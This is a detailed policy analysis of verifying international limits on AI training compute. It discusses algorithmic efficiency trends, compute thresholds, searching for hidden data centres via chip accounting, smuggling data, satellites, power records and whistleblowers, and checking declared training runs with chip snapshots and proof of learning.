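| Yearly fall | Time for a tenfold fall | Chips needed in two years instead of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1,100 |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 280 |
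| 16-fold | 10 months | 39 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 3 |

How long a limit lasts depends heavily on how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, a developer could match Grok 4 within that limit about 5.7 years after its release. At sixfold it would take 3.5 years, and at 16-fold 2.2 years. These figures are extrapolations over a very wide range of scales, and nobody has shown that the trends hold that far.

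The rate a negotiator should use depends on the danger. The catch-up rates seem to be the better guide to capabilities that some model already has, especially if its weights are public and a secret project can learn from it directly. They are less useful for capabilities that no model has reached, because a secret project would have no leading model to copy. One of the slower rates may be more accurate for those capabilities. An agreement that kept everyone below the limit would prevent new leading models, but it could not remove the models that developers had already released.

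Progress also comes in sudden jumps, which an average rate doesn't show. The transformer's 7.2-fold saving was equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Scher and colleagues worry more about such inventions than about steady improvement, which governments could foresee and would have time to adjust to. They also warn that if the trend continued for long enough, ordinary home computers could train dangerous models. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one reason their draft restricts research as well as chips.

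Faster hardware adds to the problem. An agreement that counts in H100-equivalents accounts for a chip's speed, but each new generation of hardware fits the same number of H100-equivalents into fewer chips and a smaller building. Aguirre expects a fixed speed limit to eventually apply to small clusters and even single chips. He also cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. If the same held for the most capable models, he writes, a limit on compute would not be useful for long.

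Governments could respond by lowering the limit each year so that it kept allowing the same level of capability, but the verifier would then have to find ever smaller clusters. If they left the limit unchanged, the verifier's task would stay the same while models within the limit became more dangerous.

### The case for counting operations

Despite these problems, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is the most suitable measure available for deciding which models regulators should look at first. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and riskier. Developers can estimate the amount before training starts, and outsiders can check the figure.

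Al Ramiah and colleagues defend a limit on compute in a similar way. Engineers can calculate the risk of a plane crash from long records of past failures, but no such record exists for advanced AI. Testing for dangerous capabilities instead would find only the dangers that the testers thought of. A limit on compute also applies before training, when there is no dangerous model to steal or misuse. Al Ramiah and colleagues considered other hardware measures, such as how fast chips exchange data with memory or with each other. They concluded that these vary too much to serve as a clear trigger, but could help in a later investigation.

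A numerical limit also leaves less to argue about than a phrase such as "dangerous AI". In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty capping their underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for settling such disputes in advance.

These arguments support using compute as a filter more strongly than they support using it as a ban. Heim and Koessler would use compute to pick out models for notification, testing and risk assessment, but not as the only basis for deciding what precautions a model needs. If a harmless model exceeds the limit, its developer loses some time and money under a filter, but under a ban nobody gets to use the model. The MIRI draft allows exceptions to limit this damage, even above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. But each exception requires someone to judge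 what a model is for, and a numerical limit was attractive partly because it avoided that sort of judgment.

The opposite error is more serious for a safety treaty. A model can be dangerous even if it uses less compute than the limit allows. Scher and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that their agreement would not work well if a new approach to AI needed far fewer chips than today's methods.

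### Capability gained after training

Critics also object that training a model from scratch is only one way to make it more capable. Developers can improve a finished model through post-training, which means training it further, for instance on worked solutions to mathematical problems. They can also let a model do more computing before it answers, a method made prominent by OpenAI's o-series, which began in 2024.

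An agreement can account for post-training by counting the extra compute it uses. The MIRI draft's definition of a training run covers any process that adjusts a model's weights, including fine-tuning and large searches for the best training settings. Aguirre would add up all the computing that contributed to a model. This includes fine-tuning, data preparation and, if the model was trained on a larger model's answers, the training of that larger model. Suppose a developer uses 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train a small model on answers from Grok 4. That run alone is well below 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but the total by Aguirre's method is slightly more than 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, about 5,000 times the compute of the run itself.

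Aguirre's count better reflects a model's ability, since the small model may inherit much of what the larger one can do. But it is harder to verify, because inspectors can measure how many operations a set of chips performed but may not be able to tell which model wrote a file of training text. His method also leaves out trial models that are trained and then discarded, so a developer could use several times the limit on experiments and count only the run that succeeded.

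Computing at the time of use is harder to cover with a training limit, because it does not change the weights. Two of the proposals address this with limits on speed. Aguirre would forbid running an AI system at more than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, the combined top speed of about 100,000 H100s, and the ban in *A Narrow Path* starts at a tenth of that. Such rules could stop an enormous group of AI systems from working together on one project, but they would not stop a team from running 100 H100s on a single question for a month. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would perform about 10<sup>23</sup> operations, as many as the MIRI draft allows for further training of an existing model.

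The MIRI draft does not cap the computing power used to run trained models. Scher and colleagues hope to make such a cap unnecessary by preventing the training of models that would be dangerous when given more time to compute. They see early signs that capability is becoming less dependent on large training runs, but they think their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. Their approach answers the objection only if existing models are safe however long they run. It also gives a reason to set the training limit lower than one would for models that answer immediately.

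### Revising the limit

All the detailed proposals expect governments to change the figures. Under Aguirre's plan, an international agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could prove that their systems were safe. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a panel of experts that meets regularly, and point to the European Union's AI Act, under which the European Commission can update the Act's compute threshold without a full vote in Parliament.

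The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. A government that expected to lose from a lower limit could therefore block it, even if the technical evidence was clear.

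A panel would also need a way to choose the new limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose using tests of general ability, even though they reject tests as the trigger for a pause. The panel would watch for a model that matches an older model's scores with less compute. If a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP did as well as one that had needed 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, the panel would have reason to cut the limit to a quarter. The tests would only have to measure how much more developers were getting from the same compute, not identify every danger. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't specify which tests to use, and they recommend a substantial safety margin until the science of testing improves.

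The panel could measure only models it knew about. The MIRI draft would give its technical body access to models trained with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, partly so that it could track any progress made despite the ban on research. But those runs could use only methods on an approved list. A secret project with a better method would not appear in the data, so the panel would set the limit too high to stop it.

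The size of the margin depends on the rate of progress and on how long a revision takes. If the panel reviews the limit once a year, and governments need another six months to agree on the new figure and enforce it, each limit has to last 18 months from the date of the evidence behind it. Over that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 5 (3<sup>1.5</sup>) at the slowest estimated rate, 15 at the sixfold rate and 64 at the 16-fold rate. If the panel believed that a dangerous model currently took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, it would have to set the limit at about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> or 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP respectively. A verifier guarding against secret runs of 29 days would then need to find clusters of about 1,900, 700 or 160 H100s, rather than the clusters of 10,000 it would need to find without a margin.

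## Searching for undeclared data centres

A verifier that had to find secret clusters of 160 or 1,900 H100s would probably begin with records of how many chips manufacturers had made and who had bought them. It would then look for buildings and power use that matched no declared data centre, gather information from people who might know of a secret project, and ask to visit any sites that still looked suspicious. A government can start most of this work without the suspected state's consent, but it needs that consent for inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods that don't require consent: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.

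| Step | What a state can do alone | What needs the host state's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Use its own companies' sales records, customs data and bank reports | Audit the other state's chip factories and buyers |
| Looking from above | Take ordinary and infrared satellite images | Fly aircraft or drones through its airspace |
| Measuring electricity | Obtain grid data by spying | Read utilities' records or install meters |
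| Asking people | Recruit sources and reward informants | Interview staff at their workplaces |
| Visiting sites | Nothing | Enter buildings and compare them with their plans |

### Why the search fails before other controls

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the control of AI chips into three problems. Inspectors have to prevent the chips they monitor from being used in a violation, make sure every new chip goes to a monitored facility, and find the existing chips that nobody monitors. For each problem they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold below which a policy stops working.

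They find no threshold too low for verifying chips in monitored buildings. Inspectors can check each chip individually, and if they can't establish what the chips are doing, they can have the power cut. A lower threshold makes this more expensive, because more owners have enough chips to break the rules, but the method still works. Tracking new chips from the factory to the data centre also works at any threshold, although a thief needs to steal fewer chips when the threshold is low. At a low enough threshold, a secret factory making simpler chips could become a threat, but it would be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

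Existing chips become harder to find as the threshold falls, because the sites that matter are smaller and look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more ordinary buildings of that size. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to fail first and detection to get much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They also note that if every new chip goes to a monitored facility, hidden stocks cannot grow, so the search only has to succeed once, when the agreement starts.

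This ranking depends partly on assumptions. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that permanent inspectors, cameras and power cuts are technically sufficient for declared sites, and leave out legal and commercial obstacles. They also don't consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They give no probability for their judgment that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are "mostly detectable", so a negotiator can't use the figure as a detection threshold without further evidence.

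### Counting the chips

A verifier can calculate how many chips are missing by taking the number ever made and subtracting those that owners can show are broken or destroyed and those that inspectors have seen in declared data centres.

Public sources already allow a rough accounting of who owns AI chips. According to Epoch AI data cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, manufacturers had produced 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

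Chips can be untraced without being hidden. If a medium-sized cloud company openly runs a data centre with 2,000 chips but has never published that number, those chips may well count as untraced. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million untraced chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They use that number as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster.

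The bound is less secure than it looks, because a chip's location can be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch's catalogue of individual data centres, which covers only large sites, accounted for 15 per cent of the world's chips, or about 3 million. For most of the others, public records at best identify the owner, not the address. A company in a state that wants to cheat could keep some of its openly purchased chips in a secret building. Inspectors would therefore have to count the chips of known owners too before relying on the bound.

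The count would also have to be extremely accurate to rule out small clusters. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could together track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips by using customer records and spotting large sites. The other 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000, enough for three clusters of 100,000 or 3,000 clusters of 100. To rule out even one cluster of 100, the count would have to be accurate to one chip in 200,000.

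A verifier could improve the count by checking where chips are after their sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the American think tank IAPS, compares three ways to do this. Visits are effective but take a lot of labour. Video tours cost less, but the owner can stage them or fake them with AI. The third is to send the chip a message from a trusted server and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can be at most 200 km away. That may be enough to show which country the chip is in, though not which building. This method works only if the chip is switched on and connected, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that current chips probably aren't secure enough to stop an owner from tampering with such checks.

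### What American export controls have missed

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smuggling gives some idea of how many chips a real control system can lose. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases total only about 280,000, and prosecutors have not yet proved most of them in court.

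Two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro over the diversion of equipment worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the indictment, they explicitly claim only that servers worth $510 million reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Press reports cited by Epoch AI put its imports at 136,000 or more Nvidia processors, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equal to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A treaty verifier would make the same kind of comparison. Here it revealed a gap of 50,000 chips but could not show where they were, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

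The smallest cases on the list involve a student with six chips and a merchant with 60. Perhaps a few large schemes account for most of the trade, or perhaps small smugglers rarely get caught. The list doesn't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters a great deal to a verifier worried about clusters of 100 chips.

Epoch AI also had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. Its central figure is 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. If investigators know of 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total is 400,000 at the central figure, a million at the low end of the range and 125,000 at the high end. As a cross-check, Epoch AI made a separate estimate from the number of dealers in China and their likely sales, which came to 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the evidence on exports.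 The two estimates agree fairly well given how uncertain both are.

Investigators have also documented much smaller purchases. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had bundled the chips into contracts worth millions. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. That sum would buy about 440 chips at the average price the universities and institutes paid. So investigators can find quite small transactions if buyers and shippers leave records and someone looks for them. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) points to gaps in enforcement among middlemen, although American rules already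 require exporters to trace the final user.

These figures don't show that China has 660,000 chips in secret data centres. Reselling restricted chips is legal in China, and dealers there advertise for customers, so the Chinese government could probably find many of the buyers if it joined an agreement and wanted to comply. If it wanted to cheat, it would have a large supply of chips missing from American records of sales to China. An American government that wanted to cheat could instead use chips that American companies had bought legally.

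Inspectors should lose track of fewer chips under a treaty with audits in both countries than under export controls that one country imposes on another. But the AI Futures Project's estimate implies that the unlocated share would be half the share of world computing power that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China. That seems plausible if both governments cooperate fully, but optimistic if one started preparing to cheat before the agreement began.

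Investigations are also slow. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat smuggler tends to expose earlier deliveries, so smuggling is easier to detect than to stop. In the Supermicro case, a long time passed between a US government hold on shipments and the public indictment. A verifier that learned of a diversion a year later could correct its count, but someone might already have used the chips to train a model.

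### Looking for buildings

If the count is lower than expected, the verifier has to look for the missing chips. A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, and analysts recognise large ones from above mainly by their cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Clusters of that size usually have rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is unusual.

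Smaller clusters use more ordinary equipment. The table is based mostly on Koopmanschap and Barten, who took their data centre counts from Pilz and Heim (2023). Koopmanschap and Barten don't separately describe the cooling or count the buildings at 100,000 H100-equivalents, so the entries in that row follow from the row below.

| Cluster in H100-equivalents | Power draw | Visible cooling equipment | Similar buildings |
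|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, several times as many as at 10,000 | Only some of the 335–1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 MW |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 data centres, plus cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and other heavy users |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Roughly 1,325–30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, cold stores and supermarkets |
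| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units, of a kind on 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000–30,000 data centres, plus millions of medium-sized businesses in the United States alone |

A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that it has no distinctive appearance from outside. The lower power figure for 100,000 chips assumes 1 kilowatt per chip. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives about 150 MW because it includes the rest of the servers and the network. The counts of data centres are also uncertain. Pilz and Heim's range for sites above 10 MW is a 70 per cent confidence interval, and it probably leaves out some Chinese sites and some that companies run for their own use.

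Newer chips use less electricity for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computing equipment. It projects that the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by late 2028. Power per H100-equivalent would fall from 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. A site with 10 MW for its equipment could then hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 8,400 at today's ratio. A satellite search that reliably found sites of 10 MW and above, but not smaller ones, could therefore miss more computing power as chips became more efficient.

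Infrared satellites add some information, because a data centre that runs day and night stays within a narrow temperature range. Wasil and colleagues consider this method particularly promising for concealed sites, since chips give off a lot of heat. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that satellites probably cannot tell AI data centres from other data centres, and may sometimes confuse data centres with other industrial buildings. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures from more angles, but they also show only the outside of a building, and a state can refuse to let them into its airspace.

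### How good is the evidence for 10,000 chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for satellites depends on one test, *Data Center Classifier* (Clymer, 2025). They report that the classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. At least one of these four was a small university cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many facilities were in the sample, and the perfect score means little without that number. If there were ten above 10 MW, a classifier that missed a quarter of such sites would still have about a 6 per cent chance (0.75<sup>10</sup>) of finding all ten. If there were 60, a perfect score would rule out a classifier that missed a quarter of them, but one that missed one in 20 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of finding them all. The four misses are also weak evidence, because a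 classifier that could find half of all small data centres would miss four in a row 6 per cent of the time.

They also don't report a false alarm rate. If a country had a million large buildings and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, inspectors would have to rule out 10,000 innocent sites. Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one in a whole country. Even in the United States, where companies file permits and journalists follow construction, Epoch AI does not expect to find every site. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites will be too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a lot of computing power.

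The test's main weakness for a treaty is that nobody had tried to hide the facilities. A state that knew which features the classifier looked for could change those features. The test shows that a program can recognise some ordinary data centres from above, which helps in checking whether an honest owner's declaration is roughly complete, but it did not measure how often the program would find secret ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies or a more thorough search might find smaller sites.

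### Following the electricity

Electricity records can help find data centres that look like ordinary buildings. Most commercial buildings use more power by day than at night, while a cluster in constant use draws nearly the same amount at all hours. With accurate measurements, an analyst could also roughly estimate how much computing took place from the energy used. Wasil and colleagues think such estimates may be good enough to detect only large violations.

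Other industries also use steady power. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, so a steady 10 MW load is noticeable but doesn't prove that a site is a data centre. Large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses have loads of around 1 MW, and a great many ordinary businesses have loads of around 0.1 MW. Utility records also miss any site that generates its own power. Access to the data is another problem. Wasil and colleagues say a state can monitor energy use alone, because spies might steal grid data, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring to need the utility's cooperation.

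Satellite images and power records are more useful together. In a country with a million buildings, satellites might flag 5,000 for their cooling equipment, and power records might flag 5,000 for steady use. If the two signs were unrelated in buildings that aren't data centres, only about 25 buildings would have both by chance, and inspectors could visit them all. In practice there would be more false leads, because some other buildings, such as cold stores, have large cooling equipment and also use power steadily. Inspecting only buildings with both signs would also miss any data centre that showed just one, so the verifier would miss more data centres than with either method alone.

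### People who might report a secret project

A source inside a project can report a cluster that no satellite could recognise, so this part of the search depends on how many people know about the cluster, not on the size of the building. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret data centre has an independent 1 per cent chance each year of reporting it to the verifier. A project known to ten people then has about a 10 per cent chance of exposure in a year. With 100 people the chance is 63 per cent, and with 300 it is 95 per cent.

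Large clusters need more people partly because they break down more often. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Technicians often have to fix such faults by hand, for example by reseating a connector. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have 47 interruptions a day, which implies a permanent maintenance crew. A cluster of 1,000 would have one every two days and a cluster of 100 one every three weeks, so one or two people could look after either. Builders, electricians, suppliers and AI researchers would also know about the project, but a smaller project tends to involve fewer of them.

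Governments can try to raise the chance that each person reports. Wasil and colleagues suggest secure channels, legal protection and payment, and cite the US financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to. Three people received $83 million for exposing the bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds. The comparison is limited because those three had their own government's protection, whereas someone who exposed a secret state project would be helping a foreign rival and might be tried for treason.

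The assumption of independence also fails for such a project, because a state would choose trusted staff, watch them and tell each of them as little as possible. These measures might lower everyone's chance of exposing the project far below 1 per cent at once. At 0.01 per cent per person, a project with 300 people has only a 3 per cent chance of exposure in a year. Wasil and colleagues note that an employer can also block staff from contacting the verifier, and suggest regular interviews in person. Interviews would let a nervous employee speak without arousing suspicion, but the host state has to allow them, and inspectors can interview only people whose names they know. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 ways to check limits on AI research, treats finding covert projects as a separate task from monitoring declared organisations.

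Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect little of the heavy traffic in a training run to be visible outside the cluster, because it passes between chips inside. An agency might learn more from messages about buying equipment or hiring staff. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips, so documents from the suppliers of those components could reveal a site whose chips were missing from the count. News reports and social media posts might also mention unexplained construction. Such leads would rarely prove a violation, but inspectors could use them to decide which sites to visit.

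### Visiting suspicious sites

Inspectors can settle most of these suspicions only by entering the building, which requires the host state's permission. At a declared data centre, they could compare the rooms with the building plans, as nuclear inspectors do, to check that no hidden room contains an undeclared cluster. At an undeclared site, they would check whether the steady power load came from AI chips or from freezers. Sensors can pick up vibration from cooling machinery, which might help with underground buildings, but they too have to be close to the suspected site.

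The number of candidate sites determines whether visits are practical. Ten teams each inspecting two sites a week would make about 1,000 visits a year. If Pilz and Heim's range is right, they could visit all the world's data centres above 10 MW in at most about 16 months. Visiting every data centre above 0.1 MW would take 10 to 30 years, not counting the hospitals and shops that might conceal one. To find clusters of 100 chips, inspectors would therefore need a tip or a gap in the sales records that led them to particular buildings.

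A refusal is also limited evidence of a violation. A state might refuse because it has a secret cluster, or because the building contains an unrelated military project. If it often refused for reasons unrelated to a violation, the verifier would learn little from one more refusal.

### What concealment does to confidence

Detection becomes less certain if the owner is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that a verifier could not completely rule out hidden sites with that many, or with 10,000. They also say the effect of active concealment needs much more research.

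Teague and colleagues examined in detail whether a state could run an undeclared data centre on the seabed. They concluded that it could power and cool a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents there, but that the constant need for repairs would make a large training run slow and expensive. They consider underwater sites less likely than disguised or underground ones on land. Existing underwater projects are far smaller. Microsoft's main trial, which ended in 2020, used 240 kilowatts, less than a five-hundredth of what such a cluster would need. Construction would be easier to notice than operation because it requires specialised shipyards and vessels. Teague and colleagues recommend watching for such construction because the risk is not zero.

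The possibility of concealment matters most when a search finds nothing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival has a hidden cluster of a given size. If its search would find such a cluster 95 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 0.6 per cent. If concealment cuts the search's success rate to 50 per cent, the chance falls only to about 5 per cent. At a success rate of 10 per cent, it falls only to about 9 per cent, so the government learns almost nothing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the smallest hidden cluster that a verifier could find depends on what intelligence agencies can achieve with all their methods combined, which is hard to estimate from public information.

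## Checking how declared data centres are used

Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing. Inspectors could have the power cut whenever they were unsure, as Koopmanschap and Barten assume, but frequent power cuts would badly disrupt honest operators. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check an operator's account of its work.

Suppose a company has a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s, in a state bound by an agreement that requires approval for any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The company has approval for one run, and it trains a model on half the chips for 30 days while using the other half to answer customers' questions. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run takes about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The verifier wants to know whether the run happened as the company describes, and whether the company used the chips for anything else.

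### What the chips and the company record

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) developed the method that later proposals build on. It compares a record the chips make with one the company makes.

Software built into each chip copies the part of the model's weights that is in the chip's memory and calculates a hash of the copy. It does this at random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example. A hash is a short code that anyone with the original file can recalculate, but nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. The company keeps the weights, and the hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a company that knew the schedule could load weights from a permitted model just before each copy.

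The company keeps a training transcript containing the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. At first the verifier receives only hashes of the transcript. These commit the company to one version of the transcript without revealing its contents.

Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes, and the company has to produce a transcript that explains each hash. A single sampled chip with a snapshot from an illegal run is enough to expose the run. The table shows Shavit's calculation of how many chips inspectors would need to sample each year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching an illegal run within 30 days of its end.

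| Limit on training compute | Chips to sample if the owner has 100,000 | Chips to sample if the owner has 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

For a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, Shavit's formula gives about 7,600 chips to inspect a year at the example site, or 21 a day. The odds of detection apply to runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passed the limit doesn't prove a violation.

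Shavit also estimated the staff needed to catch runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP anywhere in the world. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, the estimate was about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The world has since acquired about twice as many chips as Shavit assumed, which would double the number of inspectors needed if nothing else changed. Lowering the limit to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would multiply that number by another ten.

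Shavit left open how to tell AI training apart from the other jobs that AI chips run, such as climate models. The chips' software has no straightforward way to do this. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt from recording, and the verifier could draw conclusions only about the rest.

### Re-running parts of the work

The company could invent a transcript, so the verifier has to test it. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original. It also would not produce exactly the same model, because small differences in how chips round numbers build up.

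Shavit therefore adapted a method called proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues published in 2021. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. It trains from the earlier one on the data that the transcript lists and checks that the result is close to the later one. Suppose the company's run has 30,000 segments between checkpoints. Re-running 299 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of catching a company that has falsified 1 per cent of them, by the sampling formula for nuclear containers. Re-running them takes about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or 15 days on 1,000 H100s.

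Neither side would want to do this on the other's computers, because the company fears theft of its model and the verifier fears rigged results. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster" that divides control between them. The verifier supplies, secures and operates the chips. The company guards the room around them and ensures that little information leaves, ideally just a pass or a fail. Baker and colleagues list such clusters among the things that still need to be built, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

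A cheat may also be able to fake a transcript that passes random checks, for example by joining the records of two different runs so that only the segment at the join is false. The 299 checks would have a 1 per cent chance of hitting that segment. A better defence is to run a test that takes little computation on every segment, such as looking for an abrupt jump in the weights. A cheat could also write "training" code that copies finished weights out of the supposed training data. To make this harder, the verifier can require random starting weights and a random order of data, and test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it has supposedly just seen.

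Baker and colleagues report that Choi and colleagues (2023) found experimental support for several of these defences, but only in limited tests. Random ordering also doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). No known method is provably secure, and researchers have already found ways to defeat the original version of proof of learning. Shavit expects a state to be even harder to defend against, because it has the true transcript and may put more resources into a fake transcript than the original run used. The verifier's main advantage is that the company has to commit to its transcript without knowing which tests will follow.

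For the half of the site that answers customers, the verifier would re-run a random sample of questions on the declared model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the company has to record the random numbers it used. Even then, rounding differences can occasionally change a word. *DiFR* (2025) therefore scores how well each word, or part of a word, fits what a trusted copy of the model would have produced, and averages the scores over a batch. Occasional mismatches should have little effect on the average, while a different model or different settings should shift it. Baker and colleagues think inference could be made exactly repeatable, for instance by using whole numbers, because their sum doesn't depend on the order in which a chip adds them.

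### Whether the reported work explains all the activity

Even if the training run and the chatbot are both genuine, the site may have done a third job in secret. Its 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours over 30 days, and compute accounting means trying to match all of them to declared work. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

One way to check declared use is to calculate how many chip-hours the work would have taken if the company had done it efficiently. This is difficult because utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming. If a company with 50,000 chips reports 40 per cent utilisation for its training run but actually achieved 41, it had about 1,200 chips free for something else. Theoretical models and data from similar jobs can narrow the range, but Baker and colleagues expect significant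 error to remain.

Another way is to estimate the number of operations from electricity use. But the energy used per operation depends on the type of calculation, the chip's speed and temperature, and how much data it moves. Training also tends to repeat some calculations because this can be faster than fetching stored results, so the chips perform more operations than the model needs. A company could overstate this repetition to hide other work.

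The verifier could also compare the pattern of power use or data traffic over time with the pattern that the declared job should produce. This might reveal an unreported change of method. But a cheat might find a way to do the declared job in fewer chip-hours while preserving the expected pattern, and Baker and colleagues recommend research on whether that is possible.

All three can also wrongly implicate an honest company. If the verifier assumes the best achievable utilisation and the company falls short of it, some of the company's chip-hours will look unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such companies become more efficient. That would reduce false alarms, but it would mean giving technical help to a rival.

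### From measurement error to a detection threshold

Suppose that 3 per cent of the site's activity remains unexplained after all these checks. The figure is an assumption for illustration, not a measurement. It corresponds to the work of 3,000 H100s, which at 40 per cent utilisation could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about ten days:

10<sup>24</sup> / (3,000 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 842,000 seconds

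The secret job could therefore reach the agreement's limit three times during the 30 days of the approved run. The verifier would have to explain all but about 1 per cent of the activity to rule out a secret run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in that time, and all but 0.1 per cent to rule out one spread over ten months.

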